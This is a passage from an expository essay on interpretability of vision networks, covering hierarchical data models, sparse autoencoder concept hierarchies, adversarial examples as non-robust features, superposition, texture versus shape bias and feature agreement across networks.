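| dot, line | head | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| curve, curve | wheel | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| line, dot | wheel | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| line, line | body | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| curve, line | body | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

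Synonyms have identical counts because the class determines only which part appears, and the choice between synonyms is random. Training picks up these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a simplified neuron that sees one pair of marks and has a separate weight for each possible pair, starting at 1. In the first training step, the weight for a pair changes by

(1/P) × Σ a(class) × (N(pair, class) − N(pair)/n)

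where the sum runs over the classes, P is the number of training images, n is the number of classes, N counts images, and a(class) is the weight from the neuron to the output for that class. Suppose those output weights are 0.8 for "dog" and −0.8 for "car". For "curve, dot" the change is (0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 1)/16 = 0.1, and it is the same for "dot, line". After one step the neuron responds identically to both heads, although nobody told it that heads exist.

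### How many examples it takes

In a real training set, the counts are approximate, so synonyms look slightly different by chance. The network needs enough images for the real differences between parts to exceed this noise.

Take ten classes, ten features per level, ten synonyms for each, pairs at every level, and three levels. There are 10³ = 1,000 routes from a class down to the 100 possible pairs of marks in a given position, or about ten routes per pair. Because the rules are random, some pairs get more routes than others, and the typical variation is 1/√10, or about 32%. That is the signal. Among P training images, about P/1,000 belong to a given class and have a given pair in that position, so the sampling error is about 1/√(P/1,000). It falls to 32% when P reaches 10,000. The same calculation for any n, m and L gives

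P* ≈ n × mᴸ

In experiments, this formula closely matched the number of examples that deep networks needed to get their error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible images, which number 100 million in this example. Deep networks also failed when trained in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged, so depth alone is not enough.

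To check that the deep networks had found the parts, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every part in an image by a synonym and measured how far the activations moved. If f(x) is a layer's activations for image x, x′ is the same image with synonyms exchanged, and y is an unrelated image, the sensitivity is

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

A sensitivity near 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the activations as much as changing the whole image does, while one near 0 means that the exchange barely changes them. Sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell towards zero from the second layer onwards, and sensitivity to synonyms at each higher level fell one layer later. These drops appeared at the same number of training images that the network needed to learn the task. The order of the layers here matches the hierarchy of parts, and the units are real because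 the experimenters built them into the images.

The result depends on some parts being more common in some classes than in others. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every part equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on over 90% of the possible images. The parts still existed, but no single part was evidence for any class. So training finds parts because they predict the label, and it would find a background texture for the same reason if the texture predicted the label.

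More recent theory extends the result. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a network trained one layer at a time can learn such data efficiently. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, show that labels are unnecessary. They studied data2vec, the method from the convexity tests, which predicts its own representation of hidden parts of the input. Synonyms have the same neighbours, so training a network to predict neighbours encourages it to represent synonyms alike. Once the network has represented the smallest parts, it predicts those representations, and finding the next level is no harder than finding the first.

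With v features per level, this takes roughly v × m³ examples however many levels there are, while predicting the raw marks takes v × mᴸ⁺¹. For 20 features, ten synonyms and five levels (v = 20, m = 10, L = 5), that is about 20,000 examples against 20 million. The method can only distinguish parts that have distinctive neighbours. In the dogs and cars example, heads and wheels both always appear next to a body, so it could not tell them apart without labels.

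### What photographs may lack

The Random Hierarchy Model is much more regular than a photograph. Every feature has the same number of parts, in fixed positions, and all features at a given level have the same number of levels below them. In a photograph, a dog may be half hidden behind a sofa, and its eye may fill the picture or occupy three pixels.

In the model, each arrangement of marks also belongs to only one part. In photographs, the same round patch might be a wheel, a plate or a clock, and only its surroundings show which. Once a part is fixed in the model, nothing elsewhere in the image affects how it looks, whereas a real dog's head and body share the same lighting. The model's features are also separate symbols, but lighting and the orientation of a curve vary continuously.

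The basic model also makes all synonyms equally likely, so it has no rare examples, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out. But a network's training photographs may include thousands of ordinary chairs and one shaped like a hand.

Researchers have started to relax these assumptions. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) allows two or three parts per feature and arrangements with more than one possible meaning, but its data are artificial sentences. A tree may also be the wrong model for the structure of images. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions self-similar fractals as another option.

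Cagnetta and colleagues compare their formula with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If they assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula predicts 1,250 to about 34,000 training images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in a photograph, and other plausible guesses would give very different predictions, such as 7.6 million images for five levels and 15 synonyms.

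### Noise as a test for parts

A better test uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. An experimenter adds some noise to a photograph and the model removes it, producing a new image. If photographs consist of parts within parts, a moderate amount of noise should change the object as a whole while leaving some of its small parts in place.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and then removed it with a diffusion model. At a certain noise level the class changed abruptly, but the new object could keep small features of the old one. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and the headlights of a car became the armrests of a sofa. They also compared the original and new images in each layer of a convolutional classifier.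 Similarity in the output fell sharply about halfway through the noise schedule, while similarity in the first layers declined smoothly. At noise levels beyond the sharp drop, the images were most similar in the first layers.

This measurement relies on the assumption that a classifier's layers run from small features to whole objects, so it is not independent evidence of that order. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, a follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), depends less on that assumption. They divided each image into 49 patches and recorded which patches changed together. The patches changed in blocks, which were largest near the noise level at which the class changed. The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this peak because changing a high-level feature changes everything below it. In random patterns whose only structure is that nearby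 points are similar, the blocks keep growing as the noise increases. But the match with photographs is only qualitative, and the study compared patches by their activations in CLIP.

The model also predicts the order in which a generator learns. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) compares real images with those produced by a diffusion model at several stages of its training on ImageNet. The diffusion model produced textures first, then vague regions of colour, then object-like shapes that did not fit together, and finally coherent scenes. The activations of a ResNet18 on the generated images came to resemble its activations on real ones in the early layers first and in the deeper layers later.

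These experiments make it more plausible that photographs have structure from which a network could learn parts. They do not show that a classifier's features are those parts, since the fur-measuring network from the start of this section could train on the same photographs.

### General and specific categories

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words in which "terrier" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A classifier is usually trained on only the most specific labels, so any sign of the general categories must come from the images or the training process.

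*The Loss Kernel* (2025) looks for such signs in InceptionV1 without using an autoencoder. The method makes many small changes to the network's weights and records how each change affects the error on each image. Two images count as similar if their errors tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that the network uses the same weights for both. When the images were sorted by WordNet category, their similarities formed nested blocks, with small groups of related classes inside larger ones. The blocks were absent before training.

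This is good evidence that the network treats related classes alike, but not that it has a feature for "dog". Terriers and spaniels look alike, and shared detectors for fur and snouts would produce the same blocks. WordNet is also an imperfect standard. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls WordNet's hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, and keeps only 505 of ImageNet's 1,000 specific classes in a cleaner version with three levels.

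Researchers had earlier tried to design hierarchy into the representation. In *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?*, Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati (2023) tested two such designs on HierNet, a set of 12 datasets drawn from ImageNet with known general and specific classes. One was a version of CLIP that uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches can in a tree. The other was a ResNet50 with Matryoshka representations, which are nested like Russian dolls. The first few of its activations must be useful alone, as must a longer stretch that includes them, and so on up to all 2,048.

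Shen and colleagues grouped the images by their activations and compared the groups with the known classes. Neither design was generally better than its ordinary counterpart at recovering the general classes, although the Matryoshka version did better on the four datasets whose classes were hardest to separate. So a nested design does not guarantee a better hierarchy, and ordinary training already produces a partial one.

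### Seven requirements

Researchers have since built sparse autoencoders with nested designs too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of latents in order to compare these designs. A hierarchy links a general latent, the parent p, to more specific latents, its children c. In the table, a is a latent's activation on an image, and s is the latent's Monosemanticity Score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate it.

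| Requirement | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | "Tennis" means something to people | s |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" | 1 if s(p) < s(c), otherwise 0 |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | If "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" | Probability that a(p) > 0, given a(c) > 0 |
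| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" | Probability that a(p) ≥ a(c), given that both are active |
| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" usually comes with something more specific | Probability that some child is active, given a(p) > 0 |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger when its children are stronger | Rank correlation of a(p) with the strongest child's activation, over images with an active child |

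The last four concern individual images, but Grandien and colleagues do not expect them to hold for every image. For example, an image may clearly show an egg but not whether it is a chicken's.

The abstractness score is flawed because it rates a latent as general if the images that excite it are varied, so a latent that fires on unrelated images counts as very general. Grandien and colleagues checked the score on ImageNet's own categories, and it rated the child category as more specific than its parent in 94% of cases. But all of those categories are meaningful, so the check does not show how the score handles meaningless latents.

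### Hard and soft absorption

Sparsity works against several of these requirements. A picture of a tennis racket contains both "tennis" and "tennis racket". As with the red cube, using a single latent for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two separate ones. In an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents, it also frees one to represent something else. The autoencoder therefore does better if the racket latent includes the tennis direction and the "tennis" latent stays inactive, which is called absorption.

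These invented activations for "tennis" and "tennis racket", in that order, show two forms of it:

| Image | No absorption | Hard absorption | Soft absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty tennis court | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Racket in the distance | 1.1 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| Racket in a player's hand | 1.3 and 0.8 | 0 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Racket close up | 1.6 and 1.2 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.3 and 1.2 |

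In hard absorption, the "tennis" latent turns off whenever the racket latent is active, so activation implication falls from 1 to 0. Someone relying on the "tennis" latent would wrongly conclude that the network detects no tennis in a picture of a racket. In soft absorption, both latents are active and implication stays at 1, but the "tennis" latent weakens as the racket gets clearer. Dominance falls to one third, and the correlation changes from 1 to −1.

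A nested dictionary should make absorption harder. If the first 96 latents must rebuild the activations on their own, and none of them is a racket latent, the "tennis" latent has to be active for rackets too.

### Six autoencoders, three networks

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 6,100 latents, on captioned images from the internet:

- TopK SAE, the standard type, keeps the 64 strongest latents.
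- ArchMSAE has nested dictionaries. The first 96 latents must rebuild the activations, then the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144.
- ActMSAE has nested limits on activity. It must rebuild the activations with the 64 strongest latents, then with 128, and so on up to all of them.
- EWG-SAE divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.
- MP-SAE chooses one latent at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.
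- H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

They used activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a model that handles both text and images. Only H-SAE comes with its own hierarchy. For the others, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. For CLIP, the averages over three training runs were:

| Autoencoder | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
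|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies were therefore about two levels deep, and only ActMSAE's was much deeper. The difference was smaller on DINOv2, where 12% of the latents in the standard autoencoder's hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, compared with 16% for ActMSAE.

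Some of the deeper hierarchies make sense. In ActMSAE's hierarchy for CLIP, a latent for birds sits above one for chickens, which sits above latents for roosters, hens and eggs. A latent for angels also falls under birds, probably because angels have wings and feathers. An egg is not a kind of chicken, but Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow such relations, so their hierarchies mix kinds with parts and associated things.

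Another latent, "pool", has child latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from captions, where the same word describes both. The category seems arbitrary by appearance but is useful for matching pictures to text. Other groups can't be justified this way, such as a latent for birds against an open sky that has child latents for plants and images of the moon.

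ActMSAE's extra depth adds less than it appears to. Latents in the second level were clearly more specific than their parents in the first, but below that, children were not much more specific than their parents. About 1,700 latents also had a sibling that was active on mostly the same images, so some of the deeper levels may consist of near-duplicates.

H-SAE shows that a hierarchy built into a model need not be meaningful. Its parent and child latents reliably activated together, as its design requires, but its latents had Monosemanticity Scores close to those for random images. Its abstractness score was near zero, where chance would give 0.5. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. The low abstractness score probably reflects incoherent children more than general ones.

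The nested designs reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption. In every type of autoencoder with a measurable hierarchy, parent and child features were positively correlated on average, but many individual parents weakened as their children strengthened.

### Why the hierarchies are shallow

Part of the result comes from how Grandien and colleagues built the hierarchies. If the "tennis" latent is inactive for a fifth of the racket latent's activation, the link between them is dropped for falling below the 90% threshold, even if both latents mean what they seem to. MP-SAE has no hierarchy for CLIP because of how MP-SAE works, not because of CLIP itself. Once one latent has explained the tennis in an image, little is left for a similar latent to explain.

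Two other steps may remove the bottom and top levels. Grandien and colleagues discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, which could include very specific ones. They also discarded any latent with more than about 300 children, because such latents are often active all the time and mean nothing. But they applied this limit before removing redundant links, when a meaningful "animal" latent would have been linked directly to every breed and species below it and could have been discarded too. Without the limit, the hierarchies were larger but of lower quality, so most of the latents it removed were probably noise.

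Grandien and colleagues also varied the threshold and tried another way of linking latents. The size of the hierarchies changed, but the main differences between autoencoders remained. Those differences are the strongest evidence that the autoencoder matters, because the number of latents at the third level or deeper ranged from none to 1,147 even though all six types were given the same CLIP activations. The trends were similar across the three networks. They conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from how autoencoders train, and suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

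The shallow hierarchies are probably weak evidence about the depth of the networks' own categories. But a deeper hierarchy of latents would not prove that a network uses a hierarchy, because all seven scores describe which latents are active, not what effects they have. A direct test would weaken the activation along a "dog" direction and check whether the network's scores for terriers, spaniels and beagles fall together while its score for cats does not.

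## Features that are useful but mean nothing to people

Most of the tests so far start from something that people can name, such as a curve, a spotted breast or a tennis racket. But training gives a network no reason to prefer features that have names. Helping to predict the label is one property of a feature and making sense to a person is another, though the phrase "coherent and useful" runs them together. For a network that only has to tell dogs from cats, all four combinations are possible:

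| | Makes sense to people | Means nothing to people |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with new images | A snout | A faint pattern of pixels that is commoner in pictures of cats |
| Does not help | A neatly cut lawn, if dogs and cats appear on one equally often | A speckle that a few training photographs share by chance |

Which row a feature belongs in depends on the task. A cut lawn, for example, would help a network that recognises gardens. The dispute is mostly about the top right cell. People will call the faint pattern arbitrary if they take "coherent" to mean "intelligible", but not if they take it to mean "useful".

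### Changes that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after such a change.

This looks like a plain fault in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many such changes work by altering features that really do help to classify photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

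average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ that the attacker may make to each image, so that for some γ above zero,

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ

Suppose a snout feature has a usefulness of 0.8. If small changes to the image can lower that by only 0.1, the feature is robust. A faint pattern might have a usefulness of 0.6, but if small changes can lower that by 1.5, to −0.9, the pattern is useful but non-robust, because it then points to the wrong animal.

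Tiny changes can have such a large effect because they add up. If a feature gives each of the 150,528 values in a colour image a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every value by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.004.

### Training on labels that look wrong

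To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a new class for it, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Save the altered photograph with the label "cat". To a person it is still obviously a dog.
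4. Do the same for the rest of the training set, and train a new network on the results.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new classes at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule; for example, every dog might become a cat and every cat a ship. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

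| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is the lowest figure but the most informative. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, all the training pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, so a network that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though the visible animals predicted its training labels perfectly.

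Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they took a network trained on adversarial examples to resist them and built new images that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on those images produced networks that were much harder to fool. As Buckner points out, these networks were also less accurate on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the missing features had been useful.

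### Regularities or accidents

If the faint patterns are real regularities in the photographs, a network that relies on them is dividing images by something people cannot see, rather than arbitrarily. For a network in training, a tail is no more natural a clue than anything else that predicts the label equally well. Explaining the network in terms of tails and ears would then leave out part of what determines its answers. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless training discourages reliance on patterns people cannot see.

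If the patterns are accidents of one network or one training set, they should not help with new photographs, and attacks on one network should not work on another. Better training could also remove the patterns without reducing accuracy, and researchers could leave them out of an explanation without missing much.

The accuracies suggest that the patterns are regularities in photographs, because the new network could not have classified unaltered photographs correctly unless the patterns occurred in those too. Attacks made for one network can also fool others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones most often fooled by attacks made for the original network.

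The online journal *Distill* then invited other researchers to test the claim. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and reports no failed attempts to repeat the experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect.

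They disagreed more about what it means. Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) suspected that altering a dog image so that a network labels it "cat" also adds faint traces of ordinary, robust cat features. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. He found no evidence of them in the version with the fixed rule, which is another reason to give that version more weight.

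Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about real photographs. These examples are accidents of the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and write in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that the data are the only cause of adversarial examples. So an adversarial example alone does not show which kind of feature caused it.

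Eric Wallace found that networks can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images, provided that the labels are another network's mistakes. If the first network mistakes a tall brown dog for a horse, a second network trained on that label can learn that tall brown things are often horses, and those features are visible to people. Learning from absurd labels is therefore not by itself a sign of invisible features. The first network learned from correct labels, and some of what it learned reaches the second through its errors. Ilyas and colleagues reply, in a response to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, that this restates their own hypothesis. The effect works across different network designs, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights and must be picking up the features that the attack changed. This is a good answer for the fixed rule, where relying on the visible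 features would lead to wrong answers.

None of this shows what the faint patterns are, but Goh described two possibilities. One is an ensemble of many weak clues. If 101 independent clues are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but an attacker who changes each clue slightly can reverse the result. The other is a robust feature contaminated by a useless, fragile one, like a snout detector that also responds to static the network doesn't need. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some of the patterns are entangled with robust features, and so may be more interpretable than they look, while others come from quirks of the dataset.

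### Lens flares and birds' feathers

Buckner thinks there is a third category besides real patterns and noise, the artefact, which Buckner defines as a systematic, reproducible pattern created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph is an example. There was no row of glowing discs in the sky, but you can use the flare to work out where the sun was. Non-robust features may be artefacts of the way networks process images, and such artefacts can still help predict the label.

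One of his examples comes from his time living in Germany, when light flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route gave him the jagged visual disturbance that comes with some migraines. He had it nowhere else in the country, so it was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

This weakens the inference that useful features are real. The relabelling experiment shows that the patterns predict the labels of new photographs, but a lens flare would too if photographers usually took one kind of animal against the sun. On the other hand, Buckner warns against calling a pattern an artefact only because people cannot see it. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. The line between visible and invisible patterns is also not always sharp. In one experiment he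 cites, people shown adversarial images did well above chance at guessing which label a computer would give them.

He suggests several ways to tell artefacts from patterns in the data. Researchers can classify non-robust features and find out which design choices produce each type. Goh's contaminated features, for instance, seem to him gerrymandered in the same way as "grue". Researchers can also apply very different methods to the same data and put more trust in results that all of them share. The preprint of his article adds intervention as a test. Medicine might have stopped the migraines, but it would not have changed the forest. For a photograph, the corresponding test would be to change the animal instead of the pixels. If clipping a dog's coat changed the faint pattern, the pattern would come at least partly from the dog.

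Knowing where an artefact comes from also makes it safer to use. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. This misleads anyone who thinks the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

### A mixture of many features

Superposition is one possible source of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the fact that features with overlapping directions interfere. Suppose a cat feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", which may be as much as a real cat would add. Ordinary photographs almost never contain that combination, so training does little to correct for it. The altered pixels look like noise because they mix a hundred unrelated patterns, each of which might make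 sense alone.

On this account, a network can learn from the relabelled images because the mixtures consist of pieces of useful features. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation. It also assumes that the overlaps follow some pattern in the data, since otherwise the pieces of a false "cat" would not teach a new network about real cats.

There is some evidence that adversarial attacks exploit overlaps between features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data, forcing them to compress the evidence for many classes into fewer numbers, so that the features overlapped. The best attack could be calculated from these overlaps, and the attacks found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many numbers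 as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When features were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data made certain features occur together in a fixed pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with the final activations compressed to a few numbers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. With two numbers for the ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89. With ten numbers it was 0.16, so something else accounts for most of the pattern in that network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to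 cause adversarial examples, not that every adversarial example requires it.

Gorton and Lewis found that toy models with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and that training them on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network, so for ResNet18 they used a proxy, which was how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the network's activations. Reconstruction was more accurate after adversarial training, which they took as a sign of less superposition. But Ilyas and colleagues would also predict this, because if adversarial training removes non-robust features, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct. A more specific result is that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many features at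 once.

If superposition is the main cause, whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network where its direction is perpendicular to those that determine the class, and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with them.

### A dog head and a car front together

Under the superposition hypothesis, a neuron that fires for dog heads and car fronts represents two features that share the neuron. One could object that this imposes human categories on the network. If its training data never required it to tell the two apart, then "dog head or car front" is a single category for the network, and we need the "or" only because English has no word for that category.

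The objection makes predictions. Let d be 1 if a dog head is present and 0 otherwise, let c be the same for a car front, and compare three ways in which a layer might represent them:

| Representation | Dog head alone | Car front alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged category, d + c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two features sharing one axis, d − c | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two features with an axis each, (d, c) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

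With a merged category, a dog and a car produce the same number, so later layers can't distinguish them. When the two features share an axis, with positive values for dogs and negative values for cars, a later layer can distinguish them as long as they appear separately. If both appear, the values cancel and the network detects neither. The network can detect both together only if each feature has its own axis.

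An ImageNet classifier has separate labels for dogs and cars, so it cannot have merged the two completely. A single neuron may respond to both, but the other neurons in the layer must encode the difference. The objection is stronger for distinctions that aren't in the labels, such as between two kinds of lawn behind the dogs, because the network might have only one category for both.

A network can spread a feature over several neurons and still keep it separate from other features. In the earlier invented example of a car feature spread over dog neurons, a picture with both a dog head and a car front produces activations of (3, 3, 2, 2), and the later neurons still compute 2 for the car and 4 for the dog. The network can't keep all its features fully separate when they outnumber the available dimensions.

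That trouble may be too rare to matter much in training. If dog heads and car fronts each appeared in 5% of photographs, independently, both would appear in one photograph out of 400. The benefit of an extra feature may outweigh the errors on those photographs. So the objection is wrong about a classifier that separates dogs from cars, but such features are limited, since they work only for the combinations that were common in training. A person who had only ever seen dogs and cars apart would have no difficulty recognizing a dog looking out of a car.

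### Texture and shape

Other useful features are easy to see but are not the ones people would choose, like the amount of fur in the picture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. The researchers made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. People tended to name the object that matched the shape, while networks tended to name the one that matched the texture. For years this was a standard argument that networks and people divide images differently.

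Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the design. The "textures" also contained colours and bits of outline. The textures filled the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A network's choice between two conflicting cues also does not show how much it relies on either one in an ordinary photograph.

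Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of words. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

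| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

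They conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. But the columns are not quite comparable. By their own measurements, a filter of this kind leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling the 6 by 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, and there the basic ResNet50 still depends more on texture than people do. When the texture was reduced, the network lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2% of theirs.

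The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, so modern training itself closes much of the gap. CLIP is closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet, a convolutional network, is slightly closer. These results contradict the old claim that convolutional networks inevitably favour texture. They also contradict the idea that transformers are inherently better at shape, since the transformer trained on labels scored about the same as the modern ResNet50. Burgert and colleagues did not test DINOv2 or DINOv3.

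The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on other kinds of picture, it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in images taken from above. This may be because fields and residential areas, seen from the air, differ more in texture than in outline.

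## Whether different networks and different tools find the same units

Suppose two networks learn from the same photographs and differ only in their random starting weights, which programmers control with a number called the seed. Both networks should arrive at a division if it follows something in the photographs, but a division that is an accident of training should change with the seed.

### The argument from agreement

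Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The visual world has structure that makes some divisions more useful than others.
2. Training tends to lead different networks to those divisions.
3. Different networks seldom arrive at the same arbitrary division.
4. So a division that recurs across networks probably follows structure in the world.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a very general version of the opening premises, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the idea that only a small summary of any system matters far away from it. The position of each hair on a dog makes no difference to someone across the street, but the dog's size and speed might. Wentworth hypothesizes that many kinds of learner, including people, come to use roughly the same summaries. Even if this is true, two networks could store the same information about dogs in quite different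 neurons or directions.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that different networks seldom divide images in the same arbitrary way. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn features that reflect the photographers' habits, and networks of the same design can share quirks. The lens flare Buckner discusses is an artefact that every camera with the same lens will reproduce.

Finding the same unit in several networks is better evidence that the unit is real when the networks differ in their data, design and task as well as their seed. Suppose, for illustration, that a real unit would recur in 90% of networks, an accident of the seed in 5%, and an artefact of shared data or design in 80%. Finding the unit in another network then multiplies the odds that it is real rather than an accident by 18 (0.9/0.05), but multiplies the odds that it is real rather than a shared artefact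 by only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8).

### Matching single neurons

Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully. They give examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network, and they found detectors for fine detail next to smooth texture in the same four. They also found some low-level features of this kind in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

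The paper calls this evidence anecdotal and notes that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often respond to the same images. Ruling this out would require testing the detector thoroughly in each network and then showing that similar weights produce it. The four networks are also all convolutional and trained on photographs, so they could share many artefacts.

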